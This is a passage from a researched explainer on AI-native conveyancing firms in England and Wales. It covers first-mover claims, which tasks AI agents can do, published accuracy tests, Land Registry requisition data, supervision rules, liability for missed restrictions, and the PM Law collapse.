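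This bonus could reward conveyancers for approving the AI's work too quickly. A conveyancer who does so will score well on speed and volume, and the client will probably be pleased too. Quality is harder to measure in time for the bonus, because some conveyancing mistakes come to light only when the owner tries to sell, perhaps ten years later. File reviews can catch some of them earlier, and the head of conveyancing is expected to contribute to reviews and audits. The size of the risk depends on how much weight Alecto gives to quality, which isn't stated in the advert.

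Alecto also relies heavily on experienced people. Young reports that the firm claims its 85 staff have more than 500 years of legal experience between them. That is an average of about six years each, and the average for its lawyers is higher because some of the staff are engineers.

### Was Alecto the first?

Alecto says in its job adverts that it is building "the UK's first AI-native law firm". A version of the claim was still on Alecto's Welcome to the Jungle profile in October 2026. According to LawFuel, Keith also describes itself as Britain's first AI-native regulated law firm.

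Neither claim is correct. The SRA authorised Garfield in 2025, whereas Alecto began trading around February 2026 and Keith hadn't opened when it made its claim. Goodman calls Garfield the first AI-native firm under the SRA, and Garfield passes the three tests at least as well as Alecto does.

Alecto may still have been the first AI-native firm to do conveyancing, since it started before Farringdon and Keith. The main doubt is about Conveyd, which launched almost a year before Alecto. Alecto has a reasonable claim to being first if Conveyd began as a platform that worked with outside lawyers, but not if Conveyd was a law firm from the start.

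Conveyancing start-ups have made such claims before. The Law Society Gazette reported that When You Move called itself "the UK's first technology-led conveyancing service" when it got its CLC licence. Being first probably matters little to someone buying a house, though it may help more with recruits and investors.

### A new kind of firm, or better software?

Rice went further when announcing the round: "We're not building a law firm; we're replacing the traditional law firm." A traditional firm has to hire more lawyers to handle more cases, and Young reports Alecto's complaint that the limited supply of lawyers leads to high costs and slow replies. Shovel says that with Keith's technology, taking on more work no longer requires hiring more people. If that is right, an AI-native firm could grow much faster than a traditional one and charge less.

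Griffin explains in Legal Futures why adding AI to an existing firm might not achieve the same thing. If a firm uses AI to summarise a mortgage offer, but an assistant still types the details into another system and a lawyer still reads the whole document again, the summary saves very little time. A new firm can ask whether each of those steps is needed.

Sceptics point out that the new firms still depend on lawyers. Goodman notes that all of them use humans to review and approve the AI's work, and suggests that the label "AI-first" may eventually apply to every firm, at least to some extent. Young of Garfield compares his software to a paralegal, a trainee or a newly qualified solicitor. At Norm Law, an American AI-native firm, an agent writes the first draft, an associate reviews it and a partner takes final responsibility. Law firms have long used their junior staff in the same way. In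 Stanford Law School's *AI-Native, Lawyer-Centered*, the co-founder of Crosby, another American firm, explains why Crosby remains a law firm at its core.

The companies switch between the two views depending on their audience. Shovel promises clients and investors a radically different service, but he wants lenders to see Keith as "no different" from a forward-thinking traditional firm with some software tools. This is sensible, because lenders might otherwise treat an AI firm as a greater risk. On the day Farringdon launched, Murray-West reported that its agents would "take over the heavy lifting", while Jones (2026) reported in *New residential conveyancing firm enters property market* that its AI would "supplement human expertise".

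From a client's or lender's point of view, the sceptics seem to be right. Alecto is a licensed law firm whose conveyancers do a familiar job with better tools. Anything new about it is in the economics, and the best measure would be how many cases each conveyancer can handle without a drop in quality, which Alecto hasn't published. So far it has grown partly by hiring, from three people to 85 in under a year, but a young firm has to recruit ahead of its work, and caseloads could still become much higher later.

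Any advantage AI-native firms have might not last. Boulle plans to test AI workflows at Farringdon and then offer them to other law firms through Orbital, because a sale moves faster when the lawyers on both sides have good tools. Eden, Griffin's own firm, first added AI to its existing processes, found that this had limits and is now redesigning its workflows from scratch. Griffin has an interest in saying that established firms can catch up, but he admits that the change is harder for them. They have to rebuild how they work while hundreds of clients are waiting to move house, which gives firms like Alecto a head start.

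## Which conveyancing tasks AI can do

The size of that head start depends on how much of the work AI can do well. In *We tested AI on 43 conveyancing scenarios. The results surprised us*, Ed Molyneux separates "intelligence" work, such as extracting data and checking it against rules, from "judgement", which means deciding what matters for a particular client and property. He estimates that intelligence work takes up about 70% of a conveyancer's time, but offers no measurements to support this. Molyneux co-founded Moverly, a property data company that builds AI tools for conveyancers.

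The table breaks a purchase into eight tasks.

| Task | Input | Output | How to check it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the title and plan | Register, plan and older deeds | List of mortgages, rights and restrictions | Compare each point with the original entry | Buyer takes on a restriction or debt nobody mentioned |
| Reviewing a lease | Lease and any later changes to it | Length, rents, charges and restrictions | Read the clauses behind each point | Flat is hard to mortgage or sell |
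| Summarising searches | Replies from the council, water company and data providers | Summary with points to follow up | Compare with the original results | Buyer learns about a planning breach or flood risk too late |
| Raising and answering enquiries | Title, searches and seller's forms | Draft questions or replies | Conveyancer reads them and seller confirms the facts | A needless question costs days, and a missing one can hide a defect |
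| Checking funds | Bank statements, payslips and gift letters | Record of where the money came from | Match each sum to a document | Firm handles criminal money or holds up an honest buyer |
| Reporting to lenders | Title, lease, searches and lender's rules | Report of anything outside the rules | Look up the current rule | Lender withdraws late or claims against the firm |
| Chasing | List of overdue replies | Messages and calls | Look at the file's log | Usually an annoyed recipient |
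| Preparing the registration application | Signed deeds, identity evidence and proof of tax paid | Completed application | Run automatic checks for gaps and mismatches | Requisition and a longer wait |

Chasing is the safest of these tasks to automate, because a mistaken reminder does little harm. Mistakes about a property's title are much more serious. The Law Gazette reports that conveyancing attracts more negligence claims than any other area of practice.

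### Titles, leases and searches

According to Molyneux, a language model can accurately extract the ground rent, service charge and forfeiture terms from a 40-page lease in seconds, which would take a trainee about 20 minutes. By early 2025, Orbital's agent was checking titles against more than 300 points. Boulle wrote in Today's Conveyancer at the time that the best agents worked at the level of a junior lawyer and still needed supervision. Models have improved a lot since then.

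An AI model's mistakes can be hard to spot. Molyneux warns that a model may report a covenant (a promise about how the owner uses the land) that doesn't exist, because similar titles usually contain one. It may also give a confident reading of a partly illegible scan. A conveyancer can catch many of these errors if the software shows the original wording next to its summary.

Missing documents are harder to notice. For example, a register may refer to covenants in a 1954 deed without setting them out. If nobody has put the deed in the file, an agent could summarise everything it has and still miss a covenant against building an extension. A fixed checklist helps. Molyneux, in *The one judgement in conveyancing you can’t hand to an agent*, says Moverly's system runs more than 300 checks and reports a result for each, even when the data is missing. Moverly is trying the system first with auction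 buyers, who often bid without any legal review, so even an imperfect check could help them.

Conveyancers also need to check the advice attached to a correct finding. Molyneux gives the example of a Form A restriction, a register entry that usually means the co-owners hold separate shares. He says Moverly's tool would flag that the sale may need a second trustee and recommend ordering the management pack immediately. But a management pack covers a building's service charges and upkeep, which are unrelated to the restriction.

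Missing records were the main problem in an American test. DataTrace's *AI Alone is Not Enough for Reliable Title Search Automation* (2026) compared AI using only public records with searches using DataTrace's own database, on 200 residential files. The AI couldn't search 16 of them, and it missed at least one meaningful item in 40.8% of the other 184. It did especially badly on involuntary liens, which are debts secured on a home without the owner's agreement. DataTrace sells the database it used as the standard, so it had an interest in this result. The result also has limited relevance to England and Wales, which have one central register instead of America's scattered county records.

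Commercial contracts are a closer match for leases. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on finding clauses relevant to 41 types of legal risk. Proprietary models balanced correctness and effectiveness better than open-source models, which tended to do well on only one of the two. The test didn't cover residential leases, and newer models have overtaken the ones it used.

The best evidence on searches comes from the government. Councils keep records of local land charges, which are restrictions and obligations attached to a property, such as a tree preservation order. HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026) describes a tool that copies these records into a national register using text recognition, a language model and several smaller models. The registry had expected the London borough of Newham's records to take 20 people three months. With the tool,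 four people finished in four weeks, which is about 94% less work (16 person-weeks instead of 260).

Every batch passed the registry's quality checks first time, but the registry ran those checks itself and had also made the original estimate. The tool took more than five years to develop, and handwriting and poor scans are still difficult. Copying a record accurately is easier than working out whether it will stop a buyer from converting the loft.

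Councils also reply to search questions in different formats. Search Acumen, which sells property searches, says 54 law firms have used its AI tool to standardise replies from more than 190 councils, according to Legal Support Network's *One in ten of UK's top 200 law firms using AI*. This suggests there is demand for such tools but doesn't show how accurate they are.

### A ground-rent clause, step by step

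Suppose a buyer wants a 30-year mortgage from January 2027 on a flat whose lease began in January 2005. The ground rent, which the leaseholder pays the freeholder each year, started at £200 and doubles every 25 years. The lender won't accept ground rent above £500 a year at any point during the mortgage.

The agent finds the clause and turns it into dates and amounts: £200 until 2030, £400 until 2055 and £800 after that. It then looks up the lender's rule. The mortgage runs until 2057, so the rent will be over the limit for its last two years. The agent sends the conveyancer the clause, the rule, the calculation and a draft letter to the lender.

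The conveyancer then has to advise the buyer. The lender might make an exception, or the freeholder might agree to a deed of variation, a document that changes the lease. The buyer could also try another lender or give up on the flat. The right choice depends on how much the buyer wants the flat and how long they can wait, neither of which is in the lease.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the scan is faint and the agent reads "25 years" as "35 years", the rent seems to stay at or below £400 until 2075, so the agent wrongly passes the flat. It also does so if it checks only today's rent. If the freeholder has already agreed to lower the rent but the deed is missing from the file, the agent raises a false alarm, which wastes time but does less harm.

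Ordinary code can do the arithmetic more reliably than a language model. The conveyancer can catch a misread number by checking the agent's dates against the clause. But if the agent reports only that the ground rent is acceptable, a busy conveyancer has nothing to check and may approve it.

The lender's rule may also be out of date. More than 60 lenders publish their own requirements in the UK Finance Mortgage Lenders' Handbook. One of them, Landbay, introduced separate ground-rent limits for new-build and older flats, according to Molyneux. Moverly's software checks the handbook daily and picked up the change within 24 hours.

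Even so, Molyneux's articles give different versions of Nationwide's rule on short leases. One says Nationwide requires 55 years left at completion, while *What does agentic diligence actually look like?* says it requires 70 years left when the mortgage ends. The invented house in the second article has 68 years left on its lease, so it would pass the first rule and fail the second. Nationwide may have changed its rule between the two articles, but an agent using the wrong version would still give the wrong answer.

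AI gives more useful answers when it has good reference data. When Molyneux asked a general AI model about getting a mortgage on a 72-year lease, the answer was that most lenders want around 70 to 80 years. He then gave the same model the lenders' rules. For a 25-year mortgage, it sorted 13 lenders into six that would accept the lease, five borderline cases and two that would refuse. Molyneux says this took seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes by hand.

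### Enquiries, funds and chasing

Drafting enquiries suits AI because a question commits the firm to less than an answer does. Molyneux points out in *How would you know when a conveyancing AI is wrong?* that suggesting a question about a covenant gives no assurance, unlike reporting that a title has no problems.

Too many questions can slow a sale. In Molyneux's invented purchase, the house is in a flood zone, but the file shows no flooding in 12 years and the insurance covers flooding. The conveyancer decides not to order a specialist report, which could have added weeks. If an agent flagged every possible risk, someone would have to make many decisions like this. On the seller's side, an agent can draft replies from the seller's forms, but only the seller knows whether they have fallen out with the neighbours.

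The evidence on checking funds is less encouraging. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu et al., 2026) tested AI on American mortgage applications. The tasks included matching salary payments to employers' records and flagging large deposits, similar to a conveyancer's checks on a buyer's money. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly the right answer 77.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 76.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.4%. Gemini's mistakes included treating every wire transfer as international.

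When Toles and colleagues asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models flagged 13.3% of transactions with English names and 77% of those with non-English names. A conveyancing firm that relied on such a system would question some honest buyers far more than others. The researchers reduced the bias and raised accuracy to 80.5% with a method that adjusts for the model's confidence. They had simulated someone pasting documents into a chatbot, so a purpose-built system with newer models should do better. They worked with Tidalwave, which sells mortgage technology.

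Chasing has fewer problems of this kind. The Legal Ombudsman says narrow margins and heavy workloads make it hard for conveyancers to update clients and follow up with other parties. An AI agent can do both at any hour, but it can't make a client reply, even if it sends a reminder every day. Ambrose, in *Confessions of a cyber conveyancer*, complains about clients who won't provide identity documents or are too busy to take the call authorising exchange.

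### Published accuracy results

The most relevant test of AI on conveyancing comes from Moverly, which tried the major AI models on 43 realistic scenarios. The best model scored 70% on its own and 99% with Moverly's reference tools, which cover stamp duty, lenders' rules, leases, title defects and covenants.

This is good evidence that models need current rules, but it doesn't show that they make only one mistake in a hundred. Moverly built the tools and ran the test. The 99% can't be a simple count of correct answers, because 42 out of 43 would be 97.7%, so Moverly presumably gave partial marks or averaged several runs. The sample is also so small that even a model that got all 43 right could have a true error rate of up to about 7%.

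Molyneux advises firms to ask whether human experts set the right answers and whether the test stays fixed. He also wants suppliers to report serious errors separately and to distinguish missed problems from false alarms. But his own article about the 43 scenarios gives only the overall scores and directs readers to an online scorecard for the rest.

Alecto doesn't seem to have published any accuracy results. In their announcements, Keith and Farringdon describe what their agents are for but don't state how often they are right. Orbital's chief executive told Commercial Observer that the company's lawyers and property data make the underlying models more accurate, but gave no figure.

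The price of insuring Orbital's residential title checks gives a rough idea of how reliable they are. In 2024 the insurer First Title agreed to cover errors in the checks for up to £2 million, at less than £10 a policy, according to Legal Futures. If the average claim cost £20,000, a £10 premium would pay for at most one claim in every 2,000 policies. But First Title may have set a low price to win business, and the premium reflects only errors that conveyancers miss when reviewing the software's work and that lead to a claim.

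### Registration and human error

People make mistakes too, and their mistakes are easiest to count in registration because HM Land Registry checks applications and publishes the results. An avoidable requisition is one that the firm could usually have prevented, for example by including a missing document. In the six months to March 2026, 78,894 of about 1.6 million applications (4.9%) had fully avoidable requisitions, according to Today's Conveyancer's *Fully avoidable requisitions down 7% on 1.6m applications, says HMLR*. Each application counts only once, even if it has several such errors. The rate is far below the 55% to 65% of complex applications that need clarification, because it includes simple applications and leaves out problems that the firm couldn't easily have prevented.

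Another measure is the number of avoidable points, or individual errors, per 1,000 applications. Hilborne (2026), in *Avoidable requisitions plummet amid warning of ethical dimension*, reports that it fell from 174 in 2022 to 106 in 2025 and 94 so far in 2026. One application can have several points, so HM Land Registry warns against reading 94 per 1,000 as 9.4% of applications. It credits the improvement to better checks and training at law firms and to its own digital checks. Firms can therefore cut their errors a good deal without giving the work to an AI agent.

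There were about 400,000 fewer requisition points in 2025 than in 2022, which the registry estimates saved conveyancers around £12 million in time, or roughly £30 per point. Although each error costs little to fix, the CLC now looks at requisitions when it inspects firms, and it has asked some with high rates for a plan to reduce them.

Requisition rates are an imperfect measure of human error. In 8% of the cases the registry checked in 2025/26, its own staff had sent an unnecessary requisition or recorded the wrong reason. The rates also cover only the application, so they don't measure how often conveyancers miss a covenant or misread a lease.

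Firms using AI should be able to do much better than 4.9%. The most common avoidable error is missing identity evidence, which simple software can detect without a language model. About 17% of firms already have no fully avoidable requisitions, though some of these may file very few applications. Taylor Rose, a large firm, says it more than halved its rate in six months with new software and a central registration team, according to Today's Conveyancer.

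Outsiders may be able to check Alecto's record on avoidable requisitions in HM Land Registry's *Download Request for information (avoidable requisition) data* (2026), which gives results by customer and is updated every six months. Alecto opened around February 2026, so few of its purchases can have reached registration by March. The first release likely to be informative is the one covering April to September.

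### How much time a faster firm can save

A typical purchase involves little legal work. Burges Salmon's *Pricing and service information* estimates 10 to 25 hours for the purchases the firm usually handles, which are probably more complicated than most because it charges at least £340 an hour. Even 25 hours is less than four working days. If AI did 80% of that work instantly, it would save about three days.

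A purchase takes months mostly because of waiting, either for someone else or for the client's own conveyancer to get to the file. AI can save much more time by shortening the conveyancer's queue than by speeding up the work on any one file. If a purchase takes 20 weeks and six of those are spent waiting for the client's own firm, cutting the six weeks to one saves five weeks, or 25% of the total.

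Landmark's average of 123 days (17.6 weeks) is a little shorter. That total doesn't show who caused the delays, so the six weeks is still an assumption. The table shows the results in weeks under different assumptions.

| Scenario | Own firm | Everyone else | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average, assuming six weeks for own firm | 6 | 11.6 | 17.6 | — |
| Own firm cut to one week | 1 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 28% |
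| Own firm causes no delay | 0 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 34% |
| Own firm cut to one week, everyone else a quarter faster | 1 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 45% |
| Keith's target | 1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 70% |

Keith aims to cut transaction times by 70%, according to The Next Web's *Keith raises £2M to become the UK’s most automated law firm* (2026). That would shorten a purchase from 17.6 weeks to just over five. Consumers in Landmark's research said 6.8 weeks from agreed sale to completion would be ideal, according to IFA Magazine's *Transactions now take 123 days, Landmark research finds* (2026). Even if Keith took only one week itself, everyone else would have to cut their delays by 63%. Keith could reach its target alone only if a client's own firm normally caused more than 12 of the 17.6 weeks.

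Keith could fairly reply that a better conveyancer also speeds up other people. If an agent reads the title on the first day, the seller gets the buyer's questions weeks earlier. Complete paperwork leads to fewer follow-up questions, and constant chasing stops requests from being forgotten. Landmark's claim that ordering searches at the start saves four weeks supports this, although part of the saving comes from the buyer's own firm acting sooner. Public services are getting faster too, but that helps traditional firms just as much. HM Land Registry says the national register of local land charges saves an average of 13 days on a search result.

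In Molyneux's invented purchase, the buyer is almost ready to exchange after three weeks, instead of the usual eight to twelve for a house with similar problems. That is 63% to 75% less time, close to Keith's target. But it depends on the council returning its search in three days and on the seller, the insurer and the lender all doing their part within three weeks. The buyer is still waiting for a mortgage offer at the end, and Molyneux doesn't mention a chain in the story.

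Chasing works best when someone has forgotten a request. It helps much less when a managing agent has a backlog. It could make matters worse if every firm's AI agents send reminders to conveyancers who still answer them by hand. A 70% cut therefore looks unrealistic for an ordinary purchase with a mortgage and a chain, though a cash buyer with no chain and a well-prepared seller might achieve one.

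## Who may do the work and who answers for mistakes

Even at a firm that uses AI agents, only certain people may legally prepare the documents that transfer a home, and the firm is legally responsible for the result.

### What the law reserves

The *Legal Services Act 2007* lists six "reserved legal activities". Only authorised or exempt people may carry them out, according to the Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities*. One covers the main conveyancing documents: the contract of sale, the transfer that passes ownership to the buyer, the mortgage deed and the application to HM Land Registry.

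Most of a conveyancer's day is spent on work the Act doesn't reserve, such as reading a title, ordering searches, raising enquiries and chasing a managing agent. This helps explain how Orbital can sell title summaries without being a law firm. A regulated firm has less freedom, because its regulator can hold it to account for all the legal services it provides.

Staff without a licence can also do reserved work. Under the *Legal Services Act 2007*, an individual may prepare a transfer at the direction and under the supervision of someone at the same firm who is entitled to do so. The Law Society's *Policy updates* describes this as direction "or" supervision, but the Act requires both. The Act also exempts individuals who do the work unpaid, so buyers can legally do their own conveyancing.

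### When software prepares the document

The exemption for supervised staff applies only to "an individual", so an AI agent can't qualify for it. That doesn't make AI drafting illegal. Because software isn't a legal person, the natural reading is that the conveyancer who directs the agent and approves its draft has prepared the document, much as if they had used a template.

No court appears to have ruled on this interpretation. It is convincing when a conveyancer reads every transfer before it goes out, but it would be much weaker if an AI agent drafted and submitted a Land Registry application before anyone had read it.

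The closest ruling is the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), which concerned human staff working on litigation. The court held that unauthorised staff may carry out litigation tasks for an authorised lawyer who supervises them properly and remains responsible for the work. Some tasks need the lawyer's approval in advance. For routine tasks, regular meetings with the staff member and checks on a sample of their work may be enough.

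An AI firm could argue that its conveyancers are also allowed to check only a sample of routine drafts. But the court was interpreting the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation", and conveyancing has a separately worded exemption. Regular meetings with staff also have no obvious equivalent when software does the drafting.

How much a conveyancer can check depends on their caseload. LawFuel reports that Keith expects each fee-earner (anyone who runs clients' cases) to manage 500 cases at once, about five times the usual number. If each case stays open for four months, a fee-earner would handle 1,500 a year and have about one hour for each. At Keith's target speed, they would have less than 20 minutes. Nobody could read every title, lease and search result in that time, so supervision would have to rely heavily on sampling and on the software flagging its own problems.

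The SRA's *Effective supervision*, guidance for the solicitors and firms it regulates, describes a fictional conveyancing firm where six paralegals use a template to advise buyers on leases from one developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template and the paralegals don't know they should also read the leases. Their supervisor looks at their work only when they ask her a question. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years, and a tribunal fines it £15,000.

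An AI agent working from an outdated rule could repeat the same mistake much faster than a person would. The SRA tells supervisors who rely on samples to include work that staff have not asked them to look at. For an AI firm, that would mean checking some of the files in which the software found no problems.

### Outside owners

England and Wales allow non-lawyers to own law firms that are licensed as alternative business structures. Other countries are stricter. India, for example, bars non-lawyer ownership, according to Thomas (2026) in *UK’s SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms*. The CLC was the first regulator to gain the power to license these structures. Alecto Conveyancing presumably has such a licence, since venture capital funds own part of its parent company.

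Under the 2007 Act, a non-lawyer generally needs the regulator's approval to hold 10% or more of a licensed firm or its parent. Insight would need the CLC's approval if it owned, say, 15% of Alecto Legal. The Act also prohibits investors from causing the firm or its lawyers to breach their professional duties. They can't, for example, tell a conveyancer to skip a check on a buyer's money, though they can push for faster growth at a board meeting.

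Each licensed firm must also have a head of legal practice and a head of finance and administration, both approved by the regulator. The head of legal practice must be an authorised lawyer and take all reasonable steps to make sure the firm and its staff follow the terms of the licence and their professional duties. The head of finance, who need not be a lawyer, must do the same for the accounts rules, which protect clients' money. Both must report breaches to the regulator, but they aren't personally liable for every mistake the firm makes.

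At Alecto, the head of conveyancing is responsible for speed, staffing and service, and must pass any compliance concerns to the head of legal practice "for assessment and action". This division is sensible because the manager with performance targets doesn't make the final decision on whether the firm has broken a rule. The job advert doesn't specify who decides when an AI tool is safe to use.

### Acting for both sides

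When a CLC firm acts for both buyer and seller, with their consent, the two clients' fee-earners must work as though they belonged to separate firms, according to Legal Futures' *CLC warns conveyancers over breaching undertakings*. The fee-earners don't have to be authorised, but their direct supervisors do. The CLC has fined a conveyancer who worked alone and took on both clients in three transactions without telling them. She thought the sales would go through faster.

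The Law Society's *Conflict of interests in conveyancing* says it may be appropriate for a firm to act for both sides in limited circumstances, but warns that the risk of a conflict is high. A solicitor who does so must be able to justify the decision to the SRA. LawFuel slightly overstates the restriction when it says standard SRA rules don't allow a firm to act for both sides.

The CLC's rule doesn't obviously settle how a firm acting for both sides of a sale should use AI agents. The two conveyancers can avoid discussing the sale with each other, but they may both use the same software. If that software can access both files, it could use the seller's private deadline when drafting a letter for the buyer. The firm would probably need to separate the two clients' data as strictly as it separates their conveyancers.

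### Why Keith chose the CLC

Keith's co-founder Andy Shovel told Legal Futures that the CLC might be the better option for "disruptive and cutting-edge technologies". He also liked the chance to act for both sides, which could make some sales very quick. Keith expects to move to the SRA later, when it takes on other kinds of legal work.

Shovel thought the regulator would probably want human oversight at more points than Keith needed, and said this was fine.

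Alecto doesn't seem to have explained why it uses the CLC. The firm it bought already had a CLC licence, so Alecto may have kept the same regulator without reconsidering the choice. If Alecto expands into areas of consumer law that involve going to court, as Keith expects, it may need a different regulator for that work.

### The regulators' approach to AI

The CLC has published 11 principles on AI and technology, with detailed guidance, covering subjects such as the risk of harm, security and the use of data. *CLC publishes 11 principles for use of AI, with detailed guidance*, in Today's Conveyancer, describes the principles as non-mandatory. A firm that ignored one would therefore not automatically be breaking a rule, but it would still have to follow the CLC's ordinary rules on competence and protecting clients.

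The SRA's supervision guidance briefly covers AI. People must review AI output and apply professional judgement to it, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. The guidance adds no requirements to the SRA's existing rules and doesn't specify how many AI drafts a lawyer must read.

The SRA has been more specific about Garfield, the debt-recovery firm it authorised in 2025. Before approving the firm, it sought assurances about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Garfield's system can't propose case law, where language models are prone to inventing sources, and it needs the client's approval for each step. The firm also agreed to closer oversight of early claims, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

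The CLC doesn't appear to have published a similar account of Alecto. It licensed the firm in 2022, long before Rice turned it into Alecto. The CLC may have examined the AI agents since then, but outsiders can't tell.

Human approval may not remain the standard safeguard. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas that his lawyers rarely need to change the AI's work, and that human review might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, an immigration firm that uses fixed rules to decide straightforward cases and flags the rest for human input.

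Conveyancing is harder to automate in this way. A visa applicant's eligibility often depends on published criteria, whereas a house buyer may need advice on whether to accept an awkward covenant. But routine parts of the work, such as checking that a registration application is complete, could plausibly be automated in the same way.

### What happens when a firm misses a restriction

Suppose a couple buy a house for £400,000 and plan to extend the kitchen. An old deed forbids extensions, but the AI agent leaves this out of its summary and the conveyancer approves the report. Two years later, a neighbour entitled to enforce the restriction objects to the building work. With the restriction, the house was worth only £370,000 when they bought it.

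The couple first complain to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to resolve the complaint. If they aren't satisfied, they can go to the Legal Ombudsman free of charge, usually within a year of when they should have realised there was a problem and within six months of the firm's final reply. The ombudsman can order the firm to pay up to £50,000 in compensation. The decision binds the firm only if the couple accept it, and once they do, they normally can't sue over the same complaint.

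For a larger loss, or if they reject the decision, they can sue for negligence. They have to show that a competent conveyancer would have told them about the restriction, and that they would then have pulled out or paid less. The usual award is the difference in value, here £30,000, not the extra value they hoped to gain from the extension.

Buyers generally have six years from the purchase to sue over a mistake. If the mistake stays hidden, they may have three years from when they could have discovered it, up to 15 years after it was made.

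The couple are suing over the firm's advice, so they don't need to prove that AI caused the error. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that AI can't itself be liable and that existing law can deal with most harm it causes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists negligence and contract among the available claims. The law firm Stevens & Bolton points out that the taskforce's statement isn't legally binding, and a court could disagree with it.

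*Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) says a professional could be negligent for using an unsuitable model, failing to test it or not checking its output. A low error rate wouldn't necessarily be a defence. An AI firm might miss far fewer restrictions than a traditional firm and still be liable for missing one that any competent conveyancer would have seen.

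The taskforce also says professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when their peers would have used it. If title-checking software becomes standard, a conveyancer who decides not to use it and then misses a restriction may struggle to defend that decision.

Regulators require the firm to have professional indemnity insurance, which normally pays for a successful negligence claim, apart from an excess that the firm pays itself. The policy in force when the client claims is usually the one that pays, even if the firm made the mistake under an earlier one. An insurer that covers Alecto in 2032 could therefore pay for errors from 2026, so it has good reason to ask how the firm checks its AI.

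Shovel says the insurer Keith was negotiating with was relaxed and expected a firm with working technology to make fewer mistakes than a traditional one. That is his own account of an unfinished negotiation. A series of claims could change an insurer's mind, especially if one software fault affected hundreds of files.

A law firm that rents its AI may be able to recover some of the cost of a mistake from the supplier, depending on their contract. Alecto has its own case management system, so it would have less chance of passing on the loss.

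Thomas quotes a lawyer who doubts that complaints systems are ready for cases where no individual lawyer exercised judgement. This lack of individual judgement would make little difference to a claim by the couple against the firm, but it could make disciplinary action harder, because the regulator would have to work out who was responsible for the faulty system.

### Dreamvar and the false seller

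A conveyancing firm can also have to pay when it has not been careless. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), Dreamvar, a small property developer, agreed to buy a London house for £1.1 million from a man pretending to own it. Its law firm was Mishcon de Reya, now an investor in Alecto. Mishcon sent the money to the fraudster's law firm, which passed it on, and the money was gone before anyone discovered the fraud.

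The High Court had found that Mishcon was not negligent. But a buyer's law firm holds the purchase money on trust and can release it only for a genuine completion, and someone who doesn't own a house can't complete a sale of it. Mishcon had therefore breached its trust. Courts can excuse a trustee who has acted honestly and reasonably, but the Court of Appeal refused to do so here. One reason was that Mishcon had insurance and was much better able than Dreamvar to bear the loss.

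The Court of Appeal also held the fraudster's law firm liable, though the High Court had not. A defrauded buyer can therefore claim against both firms, which may then argue over how to share the loss.

Better AI can't remove this risk for the buyer's firm, because that firm largely relies on the seller's firm to check the seller's identity. AI might help the buyer's firm notice warning signs, such as a mortgage-free house whose owner lives elsewhere and wants an unusually quick sale. A firm acting for both sides would have more control over the identity checks, but if it were fooled, there would be no second law firm to share the cost.

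### Lender panels as a second gate

A CLC licence allows Alecto to do conveyancing, but banks don't have to use the firm. If a buyer's chosen firm isn't on their mortgage lender's panel, the buyer may have to switch firms or pay for a second one to represent the lender. A firm that isn't on the main panels would therefore lose many potential clients.

Lenders have good reason to be selective, since they may lose money if a firm overlooks a defect in the title or sends the loan to a fraudster. They can ask about a firm's insurance, experience and complaints, and can remove it from the panel, so they can set tougher standards for AI than the regulator does. If several big lenders insisted that a conveyancer read every title in full, an AI firm would have to comply or turn away their borrowers.

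Acting for both the lender and the borrower can also create conflicts. The Law Society gives the example of a borrower who tells their solicitor about losing their job. The solicitor has to keep this confidential but also has a duty to tell the lender anything important, so the solicitor must stop acting for the lender. An AI agent that automatically sent every relevant fact to the lender would breach the borrower's confidentiality.

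Alecto is on 65 lender panels, so it can serve borrowers from many lenders, but this doesn't mean that 65 lenders have tested its AI. Some of the places probably came with Gen H Legal, and some lenders use the same outside companies to manage their panels. Which lenders are included matters more than the number, since a few large banks and building societies provide most UK mortgages. A place on a panel doesn't guarantee any work, because the buyer still has to choose the firm.

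### PM Law and what happens when a firm closes

On 2 February 2026, the Sheffield-based law firm PM Law closed without warning. It employed more than 600 people and specialised in conveyancing and personal injury, according to Legal Cheek's *Regulator probes ‘potential fraud’ at collapsed regional law firm* (2026). The group had 11 companies and more than 30 trading names, so some clients may not have realised that their local firm belonged to it.

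Two days later the SRA intervened, which means it took possession of the group's documents and money, including clients' money, as Gordons' *Intervention into PM Law Limited* (2026) explains. The SRA appointed Gordons, a law firm, to do this work. According to the SRA, Gordons found tens of thousands of live cases in PM Law's case management systems.

An intervention protects what is left, but it doesn't complete anyone's house purchase, so most clients had to hire a new conveyancer. Those who hadn't exchanged contracts were likely to be the least affected, according to the Home Buying & Selling Council in Mortgage Soup's *Conveyancing sector moves into gear following PM Law Group collapse*. Buyers who had exchanged and paid a deposit faced delays of several weeks while someone traced the money. They were much worse off because their contracts were still binding, and a buyer who can't complete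 may lose the deposit. The SRA made emergency grants so that some of them could move.

Clients who had already moved could have problems too. In *Support for clients of PM Law*, HM Land Registry advised people with unfinished applications to appoint a new lawyer, and said it would write directly to those who didn't appear to have one.

The SRA is investigating a suspected fraud involving about £39.5 million of PM Law clients' money, according to *SRA acts to support former PM Law clients amid ‘sophisticated’ fraud probe* (Tuahene, 2026). By 17 April its compensation fund had paid 92 claims worth £9.31 million, an average of about £101,000. It had also returned £6.8 million that was still in the firm's accounts. By August the fund expected to pay out £30 million, according to Legal Futures' *Revealed* (2026). Solicitors and their firms pay for the fund through annual contributions, and PM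 Law was one reason the funding it needed rose by 78%.

Indemnity insurance mainly covers mistakes such as the missed restriction, while the fund is a last resort for clients whose money has gone missing. Neither fully compensates people for weeks of uncertainty about where they will live.

Regulation didn't prevent PM Law's collapse. *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that a review found the SRA had the information and opportunities it needed to act long before the firm closed. Lenders don't seem to have prevented the collapse either, although a conveyancing business of that size must have been on many of their panels.

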